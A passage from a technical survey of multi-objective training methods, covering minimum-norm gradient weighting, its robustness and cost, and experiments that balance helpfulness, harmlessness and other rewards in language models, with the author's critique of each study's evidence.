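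The inequality holds because every d·v_k is at least zero and no weight exceeds 1. If L now bounds how fast the gradient of F can change, a step of size 1/L lowers F by at least ‖d‖²/(2L). F starts at some value F₀ and can't fall below zero, so after T steps the smallest ‖d‖² is at most 2LF₀/T. Since γ is the length of the shortest average, it can't exceed ‖d‖, and therefore

smallest γ in T steps ≤ √(2LF₀/T)

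The minimum-norm rule meets both conditions. Nash-MTL, UPGrad and DualProj meet them once the developer rescales their weights to add up to 1. The conditions apply to each step separately, so a developer can switch between methods during a run. They don't cover PCGrad with three or more members, because its direction can conflict with a member.

Ordinary gradient descent on the average loss also brings γ to zero at the rate 1/√T, even though a plain average can conflict with a member. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer adaptive weights to fixed ones. The advantage of a non-conflicting method is that members don't lose during training.

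For convex losses, Hu and colleagues prove a faster rate. If every loss falls throughout the run, some weighted average of the losses approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/T. The weights in that average are the mean of the weights the method used during the run, so the developer learns only afterwards which weighted loss the training minimised.

### Limiting one member's power to block progress

Guaranteeing that no step makes any member worse off gives every member a veto. If one member's loss is the exact negative of another's, their gradients cancel under weights of ½ each. Every point is then Pareto stationary, and the minimum-norm rule never updates the parameters, however much the other members could gain. An attacker can block all updates this way by submitting the negative of someone else's gradient, and an honest participant with exactly opposite preferences would have the same effect.

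Hu and colleagues' remedy, capped MGDA, finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients in which no weight exceeds a limit C. If C is below ½, two opposed members can't be given all the weight. The rule corresponds to maximising the average gain of the worst-served group of members, instead of the gain of the single worst-served member. It reduces to the ordinary minimum-norm rule when C = 1 and to the plain average when C = 1/m, where m is the number of members.

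They tested it on image classification with ten clients, each holding its own data. In each round, an attacker submitted a randomly chosen client's gradient, reversed and with noise added. Accuracy was 54.1% without an attacker. Under attack, it fell to 21.1% with the minimum-norm rule but only to 51.5% with a cap of 0.1.

That cap leaves little room for adaptation. If the attacker's gradient counts as an eleventh, the most extreme choice is to ignore one gradient and weight the other ten equally. Capping also gives up the guarantee that no member loses, and in the experiment the capped directions conflicted with some gradients. UPGrad and DualProj keep the guarantee and still performed well, reaching 51.1% and 51.5%. When two members block each other, these methods can still move in directions that help the rest. The minimum-norm rule can't, because it stops whenever the shortest weighted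 average of the gradients is zero.

### Noisy gradients

Choosing the weights from small, noisy batches biases the direction. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) shows this bias in a problem with two objectives and 3,000 data points, and shows that it shrinks as the batches grow.

One remedy is therefore to enlarge the batches during training. Chen proves that if the batch size grows in proportion to the step number, the expected value of γ² falls as 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous bound for this method was about 1/T^(1/4). ChatGPT produced the initial strategy for the proof when Chen asked it for a homework solution. The proof uses the fact that an error in the gradients changes the length of the shortest average by at most the size of the error. The previous analysis tracked the direction of that average, which can change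 much more.

For example, the shortest average of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) is (1, 0). Changing the first gradient to (0.99, 0.1) moves the shortest average to about (0.99, 0.05), five times as far as the gradient moved. This sensitivity is greatest when the two gradients are nearly equal, and then the choice of weights hardly matters. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* detects such cases and uses fixed weights for them. With three or more members, though, gradients that still conflict can trigger the same test, for instance if they lie almost on a line. Fixed weights can then harm a member, and the paper's guarantee about the direction of each step covers only the two-member case.

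If the batch size grows as 1, 2, 3 and so on, T steps use about T²/2 samples, so Chen's bound on γ² is roughly 1/√N for N samples. Chen proves the same rate for a method that keeps the batch size constant and maintains a running average of each member's gradient. In reinforcement learning, growing batches require generating more responses at each update, which *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) warns may be infeasible.

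Double sampling is another remedy that works with constant batches. In *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) adjust the weights gradually instead of solving for them from scratch at each step. Each adjustment uses the dot products between the members' gradients, and computing these from one batch overestimates, on average, each gradient's product with itself. In the earlier example, where a true gradient of 1 measures as 3 or −1 with equal probability, the square of the measurement averages 5. Multiplying measurements from two independent batches gives a product that averages 1, the correct value.

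Let V₁ and V₂ be the tables of member gradients from the two batches, with one column per member. Leaving out an optional term that pulls the weights towards equality, the update is

q_new = Π(q − κ V₁ᵀV₂ q)

where κ is a step size for the weights and Π returns the nearest valid set of weights. Because the weights change slowly, they depend mostly on earlier batches and much less on the noise in the current one. They also lag behind the ideal weights, so an individual step may harm a member.

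Setting κ = 0 also makes it possible to keep stated weights, because the initial weights then stay fixed for the whole run. With large values of κ, the method approaches the minimum-norm rule. Chen, Fernando and colleagues' analysis suggests that following the minimum-norm direction more closely can make a model generalise worse to new data, so an intermediate value may work best.

### The cost of separate gradients

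With a fixed Q, a developer can add up the weighted losses and compute a single gradient of the total. The minimum-norm rule normally needs a separate gradient for every member. For 100 members and a model with 7 billion parameters, storing those gradients at two bytes per number would take 1.4 terabytes. Finding the weights usually takes much less computation, because it requires only the 100 × 100 table of dot products. Falling back on fixed weights when gradients are nearly equal still requires every gradient, because the test uses them all. Singh and colleagues list the extra computation as one of their method's two main limitations.

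The developer can adjust the weights gradually without computing each member's gradient separately. This requires only v_k·d for each member, where d is the current weighted average of the gradients. A short step of −ηd lowers member k's loss by about η v_k·d, so the developer can estimate v_k·d by measuring each loss before and after the step. The step requires only the gradient of one weighted sum. *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analyses a fast variant of MGDA whose time and memory use don't grow with the number of objectives, and proves that it has the same performance guarantee as the original. The developer still has to evaluate every member's loss, which takes much less computation than finding every gradient but is impossible for an infinite range of preferences without sampling.

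## Whether adaptive weights beat a plain average in experiments

Choosing new weights at every step can protect each member during training, but the finished model isn't necessarily better. A fixed average brings γ to zero at the same rate, so only experiments can show which approach works better. Researchers first compared the two on networks that learn several tasks, and more recently on language models with conflicting rewards.

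### Tuned weights in multi-task learning

In multi-task learning, one network learns several prediction tasks from the same inputs. A self-driving car's network, for example, might detect vehicles and label each part of the road. Many adaptive methods come from this field. Their designers believed that a weighted sum does badly when the tasks' gradients conflict. Two 2022 studies, one by Kurin and colleagues and one by Xin and colleagues, disputed this. According to a 2023 description by Hu and colleagues, the studies found that a weighted sum matched or beat the specialised methods if researchers chose its hyperparameters and regularisation well.

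*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compares one network trained on three tasks from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with a separate network for each task. With equal weights, the shared network did 10.6% worse on average than the separate ones. UM, an adaptive method, reduced that gap to 5.7%, but GradNorm, which adjusts the weights during training to balance the tasks' gradient lengths, increased it to 12.1%. Both did much worse than the best of 20 sets of fixed weights, with which the shared network did 1.4% better than the separate ones.

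They ran a similar comparison on nuScenes, a larger driving dataset, with two tasks. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | 3D detection | Segmentation | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.693 | 0.701 | – |
| Equal weights | 0.699 | 0.680 | 0.453 |
| Best of 20 fixed weights | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.453 per trial |
| GradNorm | 0.677 | 0.700 | 1.130 |
| Minimum norm (MGDA) | 0.647 | 0.660 | 1.157 |

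The minimum-norm rule did worse than equal weights on both tasks, even though it is meant to avoid sacrificing one task to another. One likely reason is that it gives more weight to shorter gradients, so a task that is nearly learned can slow progress on the other. Its guarantee also covers only the training losses, not the benchmark performance shown in the table.

However, the 20 trials used to tune the average took nearly eight times as long as one run of MGDA. In the time of that one run, a developer could try only two sets of fixed weights. Reporting the best of 20 results also slightly overstates how well the tuned average performs, because part of the best result's lead is luck.

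Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to find good weights with less computation. Across 19 sets of weights on Cityscapes, the better sets gave the tasks more similar gradient lengths and more similar loss sizes. The angle between two gradients didn't help them choose weights, since multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't change the direction of its gradient. Their method, AutoScale, searches for weights with the useful properties early in a run, then fixes them for the rest. They report that it outperforms existing methods. If so, adaptive weighting may be more useful for quickly finding a good fixed average than for replacing one.

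None of this contradicts Hu and colleagues' robot arm experiment, in which 100,000 random sets of weights missed the balanced part of the front. A weighted sum can give the best average score and still be unable to reach a particular compromise. More tuning can improve the average score, but it can't make that compromise reachable.

### GAPO and the missing average

For language models, the best-known test of conflicting objectives is helpfulness against harmlessness. Several studies use HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of nearly 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's responses, some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Its test set has 6,240 helpfulness prompts and 2,312 harmlessness prompts. The two studies below that use HH-RLHF take prompts from it but get their scores from reward models or AI judges, so their results don't directly measure what the human annotators preferred.

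In one of these studies, Li and colleagues test their method, Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO). GAPO rescales each member's gradient before applying the minimum-norm rule, so that a long gradient has more influence than under the ordinary rule. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, and tested it on prompts from both datasets. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

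| Training | PKU: helpful | PKU: harmless | HH: helpful | HH: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, gradients scaled to length 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |

GAPO beat MGDA on all four scores, which supports rescaling the gradients before finding their shortest weighted average. The comparison doesn't include a fixed average, so it can't show whether either method improves on one.

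Li and colleagues tested the fixed average only in a separate experiment, against P-GAPO, the variant described earlier that averages unit-length gradients with the user's weights and doesn't use the minimum-norm rule. They tried four weights on helpfulness. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the fixed average did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. Because P-GAPO rescales the gradients, a weight of 0.2 means a different trade-off in each method. Comparing the two fronts as wholes makes more sense, but four points per method show their shape only roughly.

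Another weakness is that the same reward models supplied the training signal and scored the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit their mistakes would still score well. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. On HH-RLHF, the reward models gave two versions of GAPO almost identical averages, 11.19 for the version in the table and 11.23 for one that divides each gradient by its squared length, but GPT-4o clearly preferred the version in the table. However, the GPT-4o harmlessness test had only 83 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

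### Leniency towards the objective that loses

Tan and colleagues' Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC) tolerates harm to one objective when the others gain, which is nearly the opposite of the minimum-norm rule. With only two objectives, the "consensus" is the single other objective.

Suppose the next token has an advantage of −3 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness. An equal average gives −0.5, so training makes the token less likely. PLC first multiplies the −3 by

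2/(1 + e^(2/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the penalty falls as the other objective gains. At τ = 0.5, the value listed in the paper's settings, the multiplier is about 0.04. The average becomes roughly 0.95, and training makes the token more likely. Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency fades as training settles, but the proof assumes that the advantages themselves shrink. They acknowledge that it could last much longer in practice.

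The comparison used Llama models trained on prompts from HH-RLHF, with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored responses to 500 test prompts from 0 to 10. With equal weights, the 8-billion-parameter PLC model scored 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. These gaps are probably too large to come from the choice of prompts. But the paper's margins of error describe variation between prompts, not between training runs, and GAPO was trained with a quarter of PLC's learning rate.

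Another of their experiments suggests that training runs may vary a lot. For humour and helpfulness, they tried five values of τ:

| τ | Humour reward | Helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 1.69 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.50 |

Both rewards worsen from 0.05 to 0.5, then improve from 0.5 to 1. It is hard to see why leniency would cause this, so run-to-run noise seems a more plausible explanation. Repeated runs would settle the question.

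The plain average was tested as PLC without the leniency. Its rewards levelled off lower during training than those of full PLC. Since the rest of the method was the same, this is good evidence that the leniency helped in that set-up. It is weaker evidence that the resulting model was better for users. When a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, the PLC model replied, "Yes, ticket costs are a common form of unfair or unnecessary taxation". The model before this training had advised against skipping payment. Tan and colleagues present the PLC reply as an improvement on overly cautious baselines, but it looks to me like plainly bad advice.

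They also drew fronts using six sets of weights and measured each front's hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area between the front and a poor reference point. On BeaverTails, another safety dataset, PLC's hypervolume was 31.7% larger than that of RiC, a method that puts the desired rewards in the prompt. The percentage depends on the reference point, and a larger area can come from more extreme trade-offs as well as better ones. The fronts also have the same weakness as the scores used to build them.

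### RACO and a direct comparison with weighted losses

Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO), by Chen and colleagues, tests this more directly. It uses a separate DPO loss for each objective and applies CAGrad, which corrects a weighted average in favour of the objective it serves worst. RACO also caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it. The baseline uses the same losses and weights without the correction.

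In one experiment, Qwen and Llama models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. The two objectives were quality, as judged by annotators, and conciseness, for which the shorter summary always won. In 60% of the 92,858 pairs, the better summary was the longer one. Chen and colleagues evaluated each objective on 2,000 held-out pairs by averaging

σ(log π(preferred) − log π(rejected))

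where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Across five weights, RACO's front lay outside the baseline's for both models. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the Llama model trained with RACO improved on both objectives, while the baseline improved only on quality.

When the two objectives prefer different summaries, their scores for that pair are σ(z) and σ(−z), which always add up to 1, so no training method, including RACO, can raise both. If both averages rise, the gain must come from pairs where the shorter summary is also the better one. That is still a real improvement, and the kind that a method for finding Pareto gains ought to make.

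The comparison wasn't quite even, because Chen and colleagues searched for a good correction strength for each group of models. They chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models, 0.7 for the Gemma instruction model and 0.8 for the base models. Most other settings were a software library's defaults for DPO. A fairer test would have included a similar search for the weighted loss, for instance over learning rates.

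On BeaverTails, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the weighted loss and another baseline, with instructions to prioritize harmlessness. RACO's win rate ranged from 43% to 79%, depending on the model, the weights and the baseline. When harmlessness had a high weight, some models trained with RACO were slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful. A judge told to prioritize harmlessness would tend to mark their responses down.

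Chen and colleagues prove that RACO, like CAGrad with c below 1, has the same stopping points as ordinary training on the weighted loss. RACO and ordinary training may still stop at different points among these, or one may have made more progress when training ends.

A small example in the paper's appendix shows the difference in route. It has two directly opposed objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

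| Stage | Loss with weight 0.05 | Loss with weight 0.95 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted average, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| RACO, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted average, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO's first correction points in almost the same direction as the weighted average, so its early lead comes mostly from taking a longer step. By step 100, the plain average has the lower weighted loss. The objective with little weight has worsened less under RACO, but it is still much worse than at the start.

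### Ranking responses by dominance

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, consider a different pair of objectives, correct answers and few tool calls. Their method, ParetoPO, has two stages. The first multiplies the weighted reward by a factor that grows when training extends the Pareto front found so far. The second generates several responses to each question and ranks them by dominance, starting with those that no other response dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on.

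The factor in the first stage multiplies the whole weighted reward, so it doesn't change the ratio between the two weights. If every response in a group shares the same factor, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. This stage is therefore unlikely to matter much, and the experiments suggest that it doesn't.

| Version of ParetoPO | MATH500 accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
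| Full method, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Without the changing factor | 79.1% | 47.3% |
| Without dominance ranking | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| Full method, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 71.5% | 41.3% |

The first weight in each pair applies to accuracy. Making the factor adaptive added 0.9 percentage points on MATH500, or four or five of its 500 problems. Dominance ranking added 3 points, and moving from the worst to the best of the tested weights added 8.5. No version in the table removes both the adaptive factor and the ranking, so none is a plain average. The nearest baseline is MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. It reached 71.2% on MATH500 with 2.0 tool calls per problem, compared with 0.9 calls for ParetoPO.

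Ranking individual responses also differs from ranking policies. Three responses with the rewards from the earlier example, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), would share the top rank, even though a coin flip between the first two beats the third. ParetoPO breaks such ties with a small bonus based on the weighted sum. One variant in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* has no tie-break and learns nothing from a group in which no response dominates another. *GPDPO* (2026) uses dominance more selectively, to recover useful pairs from responses that other methods discard because their rewards conflict.

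ParetoPO's fronts are less informative than they look, because each point is a checkpoint from a different moment in training, not a finished model trained for a different trade-off. A run that starts with few tool calls and gradually becomes more accurate can produce a wide front even if the developer has no control over which trade-off the final model makes.

### When the objectives agree

High accuracy and low tool use may not conflict much. ParetoPO solved more of the MATH500 problems, with fewer tool calls, than a baseline trained only for accuracy, which solved 77.8% with 2.1 calls per problem. Li, Qian and colleagues suggest that unnecessary calls add noise and make it harder to learn which actions helped.

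If all the objectives are minimized at the same point, the weights affect only how quickly training gets there. Suppose A's loss is x² + 0.01y² and B's is 0.01x² + y². Both are lowest at (0, 0), so training on any fixed weighted average leads there. Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.5, gradient descent brings x below 0.01 in 7 steps with equal weights, but takes 40 steps with weights of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B.

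The minimum-norm rule takes 459 steps. At (1, 0) the gradients are (2, 0) for A and (0.02, 0) for B, and their shortest weighted average is B's gradient. The rule therefore keeps using the smaller gradient, even though both point in the same direction. When objectives agree, there is no conflict to prevent, and a better adaptive rule would use weights that speed up progress.

### What the scores don't measure

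These four language-model studies report rewards, accuracy and win rates, but not γ. Their results therefore can't show whether a method stopped close to a Pareto stationary point or ran out of training time. A better front wouldn't show this either, because a model can outperform its competitors while every objective still has room to improve.

The GAPO experiment also departs from the theory. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) argues that computing full gradients for every objective is infeasible at the scale of language models. Li and colleagues avoid this by using only last-layer gradients. But a direction that suits every objective in the last layer may not suit them all in the rest of the network. Suppose a model has two parameters, only the first of which is in the last layer, and the full gradients are (1, −3) for A and (2, 1) for B. Applied only to the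 last layer, the minimum-norm rule puts all its weight on A. The dot product of the resulting direction with B's full gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, so the step harms B.

Some of the studies track individual objectives. Chen and colleagues plot each one throughout training, which showed them that RACO improved conciseness when the weighted loss didn't. But the objectives in all four studies are broad qualities such as helpfulness. None of the experiments compares outcomes for different groups of people, so a higher helpfulness score could still hide losses for a minority of users.

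### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Developers with enough compute for several runs should usually try different fixed weights first. This helped more than adaptive weighting on Cityscapes, and much more in ParetoPO's experiments. If there is only enough compute for one run, an adaptive method is a reasonable gamble. On Cityscapes, UM roughly halved the performance loss from equal weights while adding only 2% to the time per step, but GradNorm nearly tripled the time and did worse.

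The case for separate gradients is stronger when a low-weight objective needs protection, as in RACO's experiments, or when the desired compromise lies on a nonconvex part of the Pareto front that fixed weights can't reach. For language models, nobody has yet shown that such regions are common enough to justify the extra computation. Methods like PLC and ParetoPO need less computation because they adjust the rewards or advantages before computing a single gradient, but they lose the guarantee that no objective gets worse.

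## Training one model that is told the preference

The models discussed so far behave the same way for everyone, so people who want different things have to share one outcome. A developer can instead give the model the preference λ as an extra input. Averaging over Q then trains one model for many preferences, and the model need not compromise between them.

### Changing what is averaged

Let h be a model and x its ordinary input. If the model can't see λ, training on a fixed average minimises

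E_{λ∼Q}[f_λ(h(·))]

where the dot stands for x, and every member objective scores the same behaviour. A preference-conditioned model h(x, λ) instead minimises

E_{λ∼Q}[f_λ(h(·, λ))]

Here each member scores only what the model does when it receives that member's λ. In the running example, a model that isn't given λ ends at (0, 0) under equal weights, and A and B each have a loss of 1. A model that is given λ can output (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, reducing both losses to zero.

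Telling the model the preference doesn't help when people with different preferences have to share one reply. It also ignores the preferences of people who are affected by a reply but didn't request it. A user who puts all the weight on helpfulness and none on harmlessness may get a reply that harms someone else, so the developer still has to decide which preferences users may request.

Singh and colleagues prove two results about this design, both assuming that one available model h\* gives the best possible response to every λ. Under this assumption, a model is Pareto efficient if and only if it also gives the best response to every λ (Proposition 3.6). If a model were worse than h\* for even one λ, h\* would dominate it, because h\* is at least as good for all the others. The Pareto front is therefore a single point, and there is no trade-off for the choice of Q to determine.

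Proposition 3.7 says that minimising the average under any Q finds the best response for every λ with Q(λ) > 0. To see why, let g be the minimiser and consider the gap

f_λ(g(·, λ)) − f_λ(h\*(·, λ))

The gap is never negative, because h\* is optimal for every λ. Its average under Q can't be positive, because g minimises the average loss. So the average is zero, and since the gap is never negative, it must be zero except on a set of λ with probability zero.

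For a continuous Q, this proves the result only for almost every λ, because any single λ has probability zero. If the gap varies continuously with λ, as it normally does for a neural network, training with any Q that has full support recovers the best response to every preference.

### When the model can't fit every preference

If no available model is best for every λ, changing the shared parameters to improve one member can make another worse. For example, suppose there are three members, at λ = 0, ½ and 1, whose ideal outputs are 0, 1 and 0. Each member's loss is the squared distance between its output and its ideal, and the model's output must be a linear function of λ, h(λ) = a + bλ.

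| Weights on the three members | Outputs | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.44, 0.11 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.64, 0.04, 0.64 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 4 |

All three results are Pareto efficient among straight lines, so the choice of Q again determines which members have low loss. In the last row, the member with no weight gets the line's value at λ = 1, and that member's loss is higher than any loss in the other rows. Adding a λ² term would let the model fit all three ideals exactly, and training with any positive weights would then give every member zero loss.

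A large network may have enough capacity for every preference, but training may end before it has learned them all. So the choice of Q can matter in practice even when the propositions suggest it shouldn't.

### Attitudes to risk as the input

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, λ is the level of caution in conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which ranges from the average loss to the worst-case loss. CVaR at level λ is the average loss over the worst 1−λ share of the hospitals, counting part of a hospital if necessary. For four hospitals with losses of 1, 2, 3 and 6, CVaR is 3 at λ = 0 and 4.5 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.6, the worst 40% consists of the worst hospital (25%) and part of the next one (15%), so CVaR is (0.25 × 6 + 0.15 × 3)/0.4, or about 4.9. From λ = 0.75 upwards, CVaR is 6.

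A doctor could instead set a separate weight for each hospital, but Singh and colleagues argue that such weights are hard to interpret. For instance, people might give extra weight to the hospitals where prediction is easiest.

Singh and colleagues train the conditioned model by using the minimum-norm rule to choose Q at every step. They consider only Beta distributions, which are defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and have two parameters. They evaluate a model by its maximum regret, which is the largest difference, across all λ, between its loss at λ and the loss of a model trained for that λ alone.

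One test used synthetic data from 250 domains. The output rose with the input in about half of them and fell in the rest. The other test used weather to predict hourly bike rentals, training on the four seasons of one year and testing on the next year.

| Training | Maximum regret, synthetic | Maximum regret, bike rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Told λ, adaptive Q | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Told λ, uniform Q | 0.935 | 0.72 |
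| Not told λ, worst-case loss | – | 0.66 |
| Not told λ, average loss | – | 4.81 |

These results from 2024 favour the adaptive Q, though the evidence is weaker for bike rentals, where the difference over five repetitions is only about twice its standard error. On the synthetic data, the uniform Q did better at high levels of caution, so a cautious doctor might prefer it despite its higher maximum regret. On bike rentals, the uniform Q had a slightly higher maximum regret than a model that wasn't given λ, so giving a model the preference is not enough if training handles some preferences badly.

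The minimum-norm rule tends to give the most weight to the preferences on which the model has the least left to learn, so it isn't obvious why it should reduce maximum regret. Restricting Q to Beta distributions may have helped by making it harder to put all the weight on one preference.

Singh and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short for a given λ. With n examples per domain and m sampled values of λ, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m. But the proof assumes the combined loss is linear in the domains' losses, and CVaR isn't linear above λ = 0, because the losses determine which domains count as the worst.

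### Coloured digits

A third experiment used images of coloured handwritten digits, which a model had to classify as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The labels were noisy, so the shape of a digit predicted its label only 75% of the time. Colour also predicted the label, but differently in each domain. In seven of the ten training domains, at most 14% of red digits had the label "high". The table gives accuracy in three test domains.

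| Training | 0% of red digits "high" | 50% "high" | 100% "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told λ, average loss | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Not told λ, worst-case loss | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Told λ, uniform Q | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% |
| Told λ, adaptive Q | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The conditioned models could rely on colour where it worked as it did in most of the training data, and on shape elsewhere. But to get these figures, Singh and colleagues used λ = 0 in the first domain and λ near 1 in the other two. Choosing those values required knowing which kind of domain the model was being applied to, and the models that weren't given λ had no such help. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that turning knowledge about a domain into a level of caution remains difficult.

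CVaR also can't prepare a model for conditions unlike any mixture of the training domains. When the share of red digits labelled "high" was 10% or 20% in training and 90% in testing, accuracy was only 28%. Adding a penalty for unequal losses across domains raised it to 71%.

### Preferences written into the prompt

For language models, λ is usually a list w of weights on several reward models. Each member is then a possible user who wants to maximise the weighted reward w·r. Developers often sample w from a Dirichlet distribution, which covers all lists of positive weights that add up to 1. With two rewards and both Dirichlet parameters equal to α, the distribution is uniform at α = 1. Smaller values of α make lopsided weights more likely, and larger values make even weights more likely.

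The MO-ODPO method in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) draws weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution and writes them at the start of the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model generates two responses, and the one with the higher weighted reward counts as preferred. A DPO update then makes that response more likely for those weights.

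The best α depended on the task. On HH-RLHF prompts with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries of Reddit posts, a high α made the model strike much the same trade-off whatever weights it received. Gupta and colleagues got their best results with α = 1 on the first task and 0.7 on the second. They say a suitable α easily avoids these failures, but developers have to find it separately for each task.

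Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar pattern with a different model and training method. Of three fixed distributions, the one with α = 5 gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Setting α = 0.5, which samples mostly lopsided weights, restored the front.

The difference may come from how strongly the rewards conflict. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness and helpfulness models preferred the same one of two responses only 26% of the time, compared with 38% for the humour and helpfulness models. When two rewards are strongly opposed, a small change around equal weights can reverse which response wins, so the model has to use the weights. When they conflict less, nearly equal weights tend to favour the same response, and the model can learn to ignore them. Neither paper tests this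 explanation directly.

Panacea, a method from 2024, puts the preference weights into the network instead of the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe it as adding small trainable matrices to the network's layers and using the preference weights as some of their singular values, which control how strongly each component acts. Panacea samples the preference weights uniformly, with extra probability on those that count only one reward. This distribution is also fixed, so Panacea has the same weakness if the model can't learn every preference equally well.

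### Merging separately trained models

Developers can avoid choosing a sampling distribution by training one model for each reward and combining them afterwards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start from a shared pre-trained model, train a copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters, weighting each copy by the user's preference for its reward. With two rewards, two training runs are enough to produce a model for any preference.

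Merging relies on the hypothesis that, on each reward, the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same directions, which is more plausible when training changes the parameters only a little. On two summarisation tasks, they compared the merged fronts with those from training a separate model for each set of weights. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging was slightly worse on one task (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on the other (1.176 against 1.186), and it needed far fewer training runs.

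Rewarded Soups merges trained models, but nothing in the training tests the intermediate mixtures. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, MO-ODPO's front dominated that of Rewarded Soups on both tasks. Merging models trained with online DPO worked better than the original Rewarded Soups and reached higher scores on the individual rewards than MO-ODPO, but still gave worse trade-offs between the rewards.

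### Training against the lowest-scoring preferences

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, keeps a single model and changes the sampling distribution during training. The aim is

max over θ, min over α of E_{w∼Dir(α)}[w·J(π_θ)]

where α is now a list with one Dirichlet parameter per reward, and J is the vector of expected rewards when the model receives w. One part of the algorithm, called the adversary, looks for the distribution under which the model scores worst. The other trains the model on that distribution. Starting from a uniform distribution, each round works as follows:

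1. Draw eight prompts and a set of weights for each, then generate a response to each prompt.
2. For each reward, score every response by roughly where it ranks among the eight. Combine these scores using that response's weights.
3. Estimate how much increasing each parameter α_i would raise the average score, and call the result ĝ_i. Replace α_i with α_i exp(−ηĝ_i), keeping it between 0.001 and 100.
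4. Draw weights from the updated distribution for 64 new prompts, generate responses, and train the model to raise their weighted reward.

The prompt contains an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. When asked what animals to hunt for fun, the trained model gave a list if it was told to be fully helpful. If it was told to weight the two objectives equally, it also advised the user to check local laws and get the right licences. If it was told to be fully harmless, it refused to answer.

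In the main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained versions of LLaMA-2 7B on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness and tested them with 11 sets of weights. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains each separate model on a lopsided mixture of the rewards. Each best-served figure in the table is the worst score plus the published gap between the best and worst scores.

| Method | Worst-served weights | Best-served weights | Hypervolume | GPU hours |
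|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.29 | 2.33 | 8.79 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 2.41 | 9.48 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 1.56 | 7.72 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.92 | 10.59 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO had the largest hypervolume and the best result for the worst-served weights. But Bone Soups reached 2.41 for the weights it served best, which was higher than MAESTRO reached for any weights, so at least one kind of user would be better off with Bone Soups. The results for humour and helpfulness followed the same pattern.

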